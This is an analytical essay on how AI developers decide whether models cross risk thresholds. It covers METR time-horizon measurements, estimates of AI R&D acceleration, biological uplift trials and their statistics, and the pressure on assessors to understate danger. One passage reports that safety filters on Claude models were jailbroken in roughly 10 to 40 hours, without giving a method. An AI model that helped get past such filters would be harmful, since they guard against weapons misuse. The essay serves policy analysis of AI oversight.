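METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the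 same tasks.

Much of the remaining uncertainty concerns work that a computer cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They have improved at designing evaluations, with the newest models "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier clearly below it. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A threshold based on these tasks would also depend on the graders' judgment, so it would still involve discretion even if it had an exact passing score.

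Scores on the checkable tasks can also be too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to new testing software. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. GPT-5 would have been below a three-hour threshold on the old test and above it on the new one, though both estimates had confidence intervals that included three hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it thought would take at least eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest.

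The uncertainty was worst near the top of the scale. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the rate drops to half. If the model succeeds at almost everything, few tasks are hard enough to locate that point. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact figure literally. Almost any threshold a company might have chosen for that generation of models would have fallen inside the interval.

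Statisticians have also questioned the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 models and found that tasks get little harder for AI as their length rises from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A company that set its trigger at a fixed fraction of the dangerous horizon could have a wide safety margin in one part of the scale and a thin one in another.

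The rate of progress is easier to establish than the level of capability, which is what a threshold depends on. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. At METR's current doubling time, an error of that size would shift the date of crossing by only a little over four months. A company could allow for this by acting four months early. If it waited for a definite crossing instead, it could release another major model in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after its predecessor.

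A larger gap may separate tests from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the method, since Naam converted scores on a different index into METR's units. But even if the gap were much smaller, a model could cross a benchmark threshold long before it could do the research that the threshold was meant to represent.

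### A threshold inside the margin of error

The strongest support for Anthropic's argument comes from its current research threshold, which requires AI to double the pace of progress. In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure the acceleration inside the company, with access to training data, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate as roughly twice the earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is in the middle of that range. Adding recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

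METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought, based on the public report and the policy's wording, that Anthropic had already crossed it.

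A survey of staff would not have settled whether a threshold was crossed. Anthropic employees informally report that AI makes them about 12 times faster, but estimating the effect on overall progress requires a theory of how research works. Cotra treats progress as the product of computing power and better algorithms, and assumes that discovering better algorithms depends about equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments.

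A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that last assumption. Suppose that better algorithms normally account for half of progress, and that AI makes labor ten times as productive. If labor and experiments matter equally, algorithms improve by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times as fast, and overall progress is about 2.1 times as fast as before. If labor has a weight of one third instead, algorithms improve by the cube root of ten, or about 2.2 times as fast, and overall progress is about 1.6 times as fast. The same productivity gain would put Anthropic above the threshold in the first case and below it in the second. The calculation also leaves out that new ideas tend to get harder to find, which would lower both results.

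### Why weak tests could also justify stricter rules

These difficulties are a good reason not to let a single result decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they do not determine where the burden of proof should lie. Weak tests are an equally good argument for requiring a company to show that a model is below the threshold, which is stricter than the original policies in many cases, and for requiring someone to show that it is above, which is looser.

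Collman and colleagues, who wrote before the 2026 rewrite, wanted each company to estimate the total chance of catastrophe, with an allowance for dangers it had not thought of or tests had missed, and stop if the risk exceeded the expected benefits. They cite NASA as an organization that publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. Such estimates for AI would be very rough, and a company could bias them in its own favor. But it would have to state how much risk it was accepting, and others could dispute the number.

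The choice between the rules depends largely on how bad each mistake would be. In the earlier example, 80 percent of harmless models pass the test, and a pass raises the estimated chance of danger from 10 percent to 12 percent. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm, and safeguards always work but have drawbacks equivalent to 1 unit, they are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 1 percent. The initial estimate already justifies them, and only a failure would justify releasing the model without them. A long pause that prevented the same harm but had drawbacks equivalent to 20 units would be worthwhile only above 20 percent, so neither result would justify it. If the harm were 1,000 units, the pause would be worthwhile above 2 percent, and the company should pause unless the model failed the test.

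People can therefore cite the same poor test to argue for automatic safeguards, an automatic pause or neither. Anyone who cites it to argue against a pause must also assume either that pausing has large downsides or that the danger is limited.

Anthropic's announcement attributed the old policy's difficulties to a combination of ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation and future safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone. Anthropic had found its existing ASL-3 safeguards affordable, but RAND had described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". By Anthropic's own account, then, ambiguity was only one cause of the rewrite. It explains the move away from decisive tests much better than it explains the loss of the implied pause.

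One reply from defenders of the looser rule is that a strict rule no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones once tests are saturated. If a company must pause whenever it cannot rule out danger, and every new model scores too high on the only tests that could rule it out, the company must pause however small the real risk. This is a serious drawback, though the company could end the pause by building the safeguards or finding a better test, which the original commitments were supposed to encourage.

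The other reply is that ambiguous test results make a pause less useful as well as harder to justify. Anthropic had counted on clear evidence to persuade other developers and governments. Without it, a company that paused might convince nobody and leave the work to its rivals. This argument connects weak tests to a looser commitment, but it depends on a prediction about how rivals and governments would respond.

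### Developers' control over the evidence

Critics can also object that companies help create the uncertainty they cite. Developers decide how many people work on evaluation, how much effort goes into elicitation and how long to wait for results. Collman and colleagues argue that competition gives developers strong incentives to avoid honestly assessing total risk, in ways they can plausibly deny. A company that would have to act on a clear positive result has little commercial reason to pay for a test that might produce one.

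Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for the poor state of the tests than lack of money alone. Anthropic complained that by the time it finished a long biological study, more powerful models were available. Timing two skilled people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or $640,000 at $200 an hour. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, though a large one for most academics.

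But a developer can delay its own next model until a study ends, even if it cannot delay anyone else's. An old study can also still be informative, because if it found that last year's model was dangerous, this year's stronger one probably is too. Only a reassuring result goes out of date quickly. The time studies take is therefore a better excuse for failing to prove that a new model is safe than for failing to notice that it is dangerous.

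The best reply to the charge that this uncertainty is convenient for developers is that METR, which does not sell AI models and has strong reason to want clear measurements, has run into the same problems. It too struggled to tell whether Anthropic had reached a doubling of progress. More effort does help. When models could complete nearly all of METR's old tasks, harder ones restored some ability to distinguish between them. Companies could probably have gathered better evidence, but even unlimited spending probably would not have produced decisive tests for every threshold.

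Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of the uncertainty was avoidable. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but readers could not check its reasoning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a partial remedy. The company would regularly measure how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. That would reduce the company's control over the evidence, but it would still decide how to act on that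 evidence.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing measured limits again. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which gives models much of their ability in science and programming. Developers can measure loss far more precisely than they can measure a model's ability to help build a weapon, but they would still have to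 judge which level of loss is dangerous.

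## The argument that uplift depends on a comparison no test can fix

The danger a model adds depends on what people could already do without it. A model that explains a laboratory method no better than a free textbook adds very little. Safety frameworks therefore define most of their biological thresholds by uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. To measure uplift, a company needs a counterfactual baseline, which is that person's chance without the model. Even a perfect test of the model alone cannot supply this baseline, so someone has to choose it, and the choice can determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

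Anthropic's first policy already compared its models with search engines and textbooks, so the problem is as old as the frameworks. It became pressing only when models began to beat experts on most biology benchmarks. Writing for METR (2026), a researcher who co-authored the largest laboratory trial so far argues that companies now also need studies of people using the models.

### Differences and ratios

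Let p₁ be a person's chance of success with the model and p₀ the chance without it. Uplift is the difference, p₁ − p₀, in percentage points. Researchers also express it as a ratio, p₁/p₀. If two models share a baseline, both forms rank them the same way. But companies often test different people, and then the rankings can conflict. Suppose a company tests model A on novices and model B on trained biologists:

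| | Success without model | Success with model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, novices | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| Model B, biologists | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

Model A looks more dangerous if uplift is measured as a ratio, and model B if it is measured as a difference. The expected number of extra successes is the difference in success rate multiplied by the number of people who try. If 100 novices and 100 biologists tried, model A would add 4 successes among the novices and model B would add 20 among the biologists. If the number of novices rose to 1,000, model A would add 40 and model B would still add 20. A ratio alone can also exaggerate the danger, because a fivefold rise from one in a million is only five in a million.

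### Why the baseline moves

Suppose a novice has a 2 percent chance of success with a search engine, 9 percent with a rival's model and 10 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 8 percentage points, or a factor of five, compared with search, but only 1 point, or a factor of about 1.1, compared with the rival's model.

The 1-point figure is the new model's marginal risk. The rival could make the same comparison and find that its own model adds nothing. Each company could then truthfully report a negligible marginal risk, although the two models together had raised a novice's chance about fivefold. Similarly, if each release adds one point to the last, eight releases raise the novice's chance from 2 percent to 10 percent without any of them looking significant.

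The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns of this "shifting goalpost" and describes how the Forum's member companies had handled it differently by May 2025. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021. Amazon used other publicly available research and tools, a baseline that rises whenever someone releases a better free model. The Forum considers the right choice an open question, since a fixed year may become too inflexible as the world changes.

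OpenAI's policy uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model crosses its biological threshold, but it can consider rivals' models when deciding on safeguards. The threshold uses a 2021 baseline, so a rival's later model cannot reduce the uplift that OpenAI measures. But when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the threshold. A separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

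Marginal risk also best connects this explanation to Anthropic's decision to drop its implied pause. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, holding back one more model prevents little harm. That reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company follows it, none of them will hold back their models.

Uplift also depends on who is being helped. A model that explains the basics well could help a novice a great deal and a professor hardly at all, while one that is good at designing new experiments might do the reverse. The Forum found full agreement among companies only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled people.

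### "Net new" and "significant"

OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it without frontier AI, using only existing tools such as those of 2021. Whether a harm counts as new depends on how the outcome is described, including its scale, its cost and the kind of person responsible. Biological weapons are not new, because governments have built them, but a cheap one made by a novice would be. An official can therefore make almost any risk count as new by describing the outcome narrowly enough, or exclude most risks by describing it broadly.

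Every company's threshold also contains a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, developers must use their own judgment about how much uplift those words require, which makes it hard to compare one company's findings with another's. Fixing the baseline year does not settle whether a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent is significant, since it triples the chance of success but adds only two percentage points.

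A company could settle how much uplift counts as "significant" by choosing a number, as Karnofsky did when he suggested that a 10 percent chance of success might count as substantial. It would still need some baseline to measure uplift against.

Not every threshold needs a baseline, either. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity describes what a model can do without human intervention, and Anthropic's 2023 autonomy threshold counted tasks that a model completed alone. The fact that uplift is counterfactual cannot explain why companies came to rely on judgment in those cases.

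### How many people a trial needs

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the model. To distinguish success rates of p₀ and p₁, each group needs about this many people:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the model makes no difference, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (its power).

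For success rates of 10 and 20 percent, the numerator is (0.990 + 0.421)², or about 1.99, and the denominator is 0.01, so each group needs about 199 people. Telling 5 percent from 10 percent takes about 435 people per group, and telling 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 2,300. The rarer success is, the more people a trial needs to detect a doubling. A company can run a smaller trial if it sets easier tasks, but success at easy tasks reveals less about the ability to build a weapon.

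### The 2025 laboratory trial

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had supported an extensive laboratory trial but did not name it. The most likely candidate is a trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit. In their paper on that trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) thank staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, for help with the trial's design and operations. The Frontier Model Forum was one of its three funders.

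The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to complete harmless tasks resembling steps in dangerous work. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

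The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data were compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead.

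Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90 percent power. At the rate actually seen without models, the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Outsiders had also expected more success. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 forecasters and experts, whose median prediction was 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. The virologists among them predicted 30 and 40 percent.

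Other results from the trial suggest that models may have helped. On the core task with the highest success rates, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered comparison.

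The trial supports Anthropic's description of its evidence as ambiguous. It makes a very large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a modest uplift from none.

### Other trials

Earlier hands-on studies either had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. With five people in each group, even three successes in one group and none in the other would not be statistically significant.

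Trials using written questions and computer tasks have found clearer effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people without scientific backgrounds on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds on longer computer tasks. Novices with models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.6 to 6.9). Much of that advantage may disappear in a laboratory, where people also need practical skill.

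Anthropic ran a smaller trial in 2025, in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten members, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. *Dual-Use Risk*, an online teaching page, gives the uplift as 2.53 times. That number measures how much better the written plans were, which may be very different from how much more likely anyone was to carry one out. The Institute listed no comparable trial for any of the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

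Anthropic has also tested people with doctorates in biology. In a 2026 trial, those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define for inventing something new than for following an established method.

That scarcity affects Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns help for well-resourced teams developing novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach it. In a review of the public evidence, MCNAIR objected that this verdict depended mostly on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Such a small panel can spot obvious strengths and mistakes, but it cannot usefully estimate uplift.

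### Results that arrive late

Four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was running. The trial ended on August 22, 2025, and Hong and colleagues published its results on February 18, 2026. By then, the newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had been available for about six months, and Claude Opus 4 for nearly nine. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because the company could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. The best evidence on that question arrived when the model was already out of date.

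Newer models might change the result, which would make the delay matter more. In November, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, published a reanalysis titled *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

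On one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 finished. That suggested most of them lacked the hands-on skill to complete the task. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable approach in their last attempt, so the success rate among people with a sound plan could have been as high as 41 percent, not 21 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift. Their reanalysis weakens the case for using the 2025 result to reassure people about models released since, though it doesn't measure the uplift those models provide.

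### From participants to attackers

A company could estimate uplift among trial participants precisely and still be unsure how great the danger is. The number of extra attacks also depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and how long they persist, and nobody observes these directly.

Trial participants have an easier task than attackers in some ways and a harder one in others. Active Site paid its participants and supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, while an attacker would have to obtain these in secret. But participants could not study outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

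Uplift can change considerably with the number of attempts a person makes. Suppose a model raises the chance of success in one eight-week attempt from 5 percent to 10 percent. If a person makes six independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 26 percent without the model and 47 percent with it. The difference grows from 5 percentage points to about 20, while the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8. Real attempts would not be independent, since people learn from failure.

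Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against safety assessments that rely on attackers lacking practical skill, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemistry to build a bomb. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, likewise caution biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Neither argument is evidence of how many capable attackers exist, though even one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

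Companies can learn something about attackers from misuse of their own products. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release and described some of the cases as state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. If he is right, some of the people seeking help are very different from the undergraduates in Active Site's trial. But a company sees only the misuse it detects, and it can't see what people do with models they run themselves.

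Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to go from trial results to real-world risk by estimating how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. When the forecasters imagined a new trial in which 25 percent of people succeeded with models and 5 percent without, their median rose to 0.7 percent. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus only about doubled their median estimate of the risk, and both increases were far smaller than the range of their original answers.

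### A rule fixed in advance

This uncertainty makes it hard to know how dangerous a model is, but a company can still follow a rule. It could fix the baseline, the design and the result that would require stronger safeguards before a trial begins. The METR article recommends thinking in advance about which results should trigger them, and gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a finding that would matter for policy.

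Such rules would have produced a clear decision from the inconclusive trial of 2025. A standard calculation from its counts puts the uplift between about −10 and +7 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. A company that had promised stronger safeguards unless the trial ruled out an uplift of 5 points would have had to apply them, but not if it had set the number at 10. Choosing the number would take judgment, but the company could choose it before knowing which choice would be convenient.

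A better trial would also be affordable. If a model gave no uplift and about 6 percent of people succeeded without it, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out an uplift of 5 percentage points. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, so a trial with 700 participants would cost less than $9 million even if every cost rose in proportion. METR reports that most costs are fixed and that the main obstacle is finding skilled staff. A team of four took more than a year to set up and run the first trial.

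As capable models spread, a trial with a fixed baseline would increasingly measure what AI in general adds rather than the effect of one company's model. Active Site already had to block AI summaries in search results to create a group without AI. Under such a rule, a company might have to restrict its model heavily even though attackers could get equivalent help elsewhere.

A fixed trial would also miss dangers it was not designed to detect, such as the help a model gives experts or new software that makes the model easier to use. Because trials take months, the rule would often apply to models already in use. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. It acknowledges that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download the model.

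The hardest drawback of a strict rule to accept would be that a company could not act on evidence that arrives between trials. If it discovered that newer models no longer make the old mistakes, it would have to wait for the next trial to respond. A company could avoid this by letting officials add safeguards based on other evidence, but not remove those the trial required. It would then keep some protections that rivals' models had made nearly pointless, which would leave its customers worse off.

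## The argument that automatic consequences distort risk assessment

Officials who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold usually know how much a positive verdict would hurt their company, and this can affect the verdict. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and had urged it since February 2025, made this problem central to his case. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he described the rewrite as "first and foremost" a correction of design flaws and denied that Anthropic was reacting to a high risk from current models or to a recent loss of hope in regulation.

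Anthropic had chosen safeguards for future models that would make the risk low, without asking whether it could build them. It could not build some of them in time, so it would have had to stop or slow down drastically if a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed these thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track.

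### Safeguards Anthropic could not build in time

Two thresholds worried Karnofsky most: substantial help to a state weapons program, and dramatic acceleration of AI research. Staff generally took the old policy to mean that once models crossed these thresholds, Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. It might also need equally strong defenses against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's protections. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

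Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that the top security level, SL5, is not yet possible, but the next standard in Anthropic's old policy may have been lower. Williams and Freund equate that standard with SL4, one level below SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Still, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, agrees with Karnofsky about feasibility. He recalls repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that they could not protect the weights from states. He thinks building the necessary infrastructure would halt frontier training for months, if not years.

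Karnofsky accepts some responsibility for the design because he helped METR develop the original idea. He had expected companies to object to anything they could not do, and thought some safeguards might turn out easier than they looked. If they weren't, he thought it was still useful to agree on what was desirable and "figure something out" later. He had not expected people to treat the result as a set of hard promises that would be very difficult to revise.

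He found the preparations for the next level "daunting and abstract". Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the thresholds were still far away. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

### What an achievable goal accomplished

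Anthropic had more success with its ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks. Karnofsky describes the old policy as a forcing function, meaning that it pushed people to finish work they might otherwise put off. Researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen requests and answers, largely because the policy created pressure to make models resist jailbreaks.

Besides developing the filters, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into its products and keep them cheap to run. It needed other staff to handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and check that partners offering the models used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that without a publicly declared goal, only some of them would have worked on preventing jailbreaks, and the protection would have been weak.

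He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Habryka estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model in roughly 10 hours. Another commenter pointed out that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which was outside the announced scope of the filters. A researcher whose team later got past the biological filters said this took about 40 person-hours and that the flaw had since been fixed. Even 40 hours is a small part of a weapons project, so a goal can be achievable and lead to a lot of real work without providing enough protection.

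The record on security is more mixed. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 had to stop sophisticated employees who already had access to the weights. Karnofsky considered that unrealistic in the time available, while the weaker interpretation required little more than Anthropic was probably doing anyway. The company worked hard to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected more ordinary security work.

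He concluded that the best goals are ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic chose its Roadmap goals on that basis. He suggests that a runner chasing a personal record will run faster than one chasing a world record. The bug bounty goal described earlier is an encouraging example. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could meet the goal, but it built an automated system that met it nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's own comparison with bounties it had run between April and September.

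Karnofsky thinks that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews can provide most of the motivation that the threat of a pause once provided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that public goals help but considers them weak once a company no longer wants to meet them. He argues that public anger over a broken promise was what had enforced the old commitments.

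### How a costly verdict raises the standard of proof

A simple model, built on the earlier comparison of harms and drawbacks, shows how the cost of a verdict can affect it. Let p be the probability, in an assessor's view, that an AI model has crossed the threshold. Let B be the benefit of acting if it has, and C the cost of declaring a crossing, which the company pays whether or not the verdict is right. The assessor declares a crossing only if:

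p × B > C, or equivalently p > C/B

Suppose B is 100 and the assessor initially puts the probability of a crossing at 10 percent. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence must be, measured as the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a crossing.

| Cost of declaring | Probability needed | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | None |
| 20 | 20% | 2.25 |
| 60 | 60% | 13.5 |
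| 90 | 90% | 81 |
| 120 | Never declares | – |

Raising the cost from 20 to 60 triples the probability needed but requires evidence six times as strong. The saturated biology test described earlier, with a strength of about 1.24, would not be enough even at a cost of 20. In an earlier generation, when few harmless models passed, the same test had a strength of about 20, which would be enough at a cost of 60 but not at 90.

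It is often sensible to require strong evidence before taking an expensive step, but here the public learns about the danger from the same verdict that determines whether the company must pause. If a pause is expensive enough, an assessor who gives a model a 50 percent chance of being dangerous will report that it has not crossed the threshold. Readers may then think the model is probably safe, which the assessor does not believe.

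A company's interests can make this worse, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If the company counts only half the benefit of preventing that harm, B falls to 50. At a cost of 20, the probability needed to declare a crossing then rises from 20 percent to 40 percent. At a cost of 60, the company would never declare a crossing, even if it were certain. The calculation assumes that the assessor estimates p honestly, but pressure could lower the estimate.

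Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to separate assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. The company can describe a substantial risk and then explain why it is going ahead, and Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier when the conclusion no longer brings an unreasonable penalty. But the company still has some reason to play down risks, since an alarming report could worry customers, investors and regulators.

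### What the testimony establishes

Karnofsky worked on these assessments, and what he admits is unflattering to Anthropic, his employer, although it also supports a rewrite that he wanted. His account is good evidence that staff felt pressure, but not that the pressure led them to a wrong answer. He gives no example of a verdict that pressure changed, and he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

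Drake Thomas of Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, offers some support for this argument. He felt "something like mourning or grief" for the first policy but thought its approach distorted both incentives and beliefs. Before the rewrite, in August 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* had also warned that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

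Burdensome consequences do not always stop a developer from finding that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI declared Astra Critical for cybersecurity even though doing so brought stricter requirements during development. But OpenAI's pause in training lasted weeks, and the evidence was unusually clear. Anthropic's staff were contemplating a pause of perhaps years, on evidence that might never be as clear.

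### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund considered three things Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept its promise and paused when it lacked the required safeguards. By its own reasoning, it would then have lost its ability to do useful safety research.
- It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came. Williams and Freund objected that this would have given Anthropic an incentive to describe its added risk as small even when it was not.
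- It could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures, as it did.

They preferred the last option because they considered it the most honest. Their objection to the escape clause is persuasive, since the clause depended on the idea that Anthropic would add little risk. This would have shifted some of the pressure on the company from denying that its model was dangerous to denying that the model added much to existing dangers. Karnofsky also thought that using the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

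The third option only reduces this incentive, because Anthropic can still justify a decision partly by its marginal risk. The new policy may also make growing danger harder to notice. Mowshowitz cites a worry from Chris Painter of METR about "frog-boiling", in which risk rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

Anthropic also had options between a multi-year pause and no automatic consequence. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, or promising minimum staffing for safety goals. If such a measure cost 5 units in the model above, an assessor would need only a 5 percent probability to declare a crossing. Karnofsky's argument is strong against consequences a company cannot afford, but it is not a reason to avoid cheaper ones, and Anthropic kept one automatic consequence, the ASL-3 protections.

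### Whether outside assessors could remove the bias

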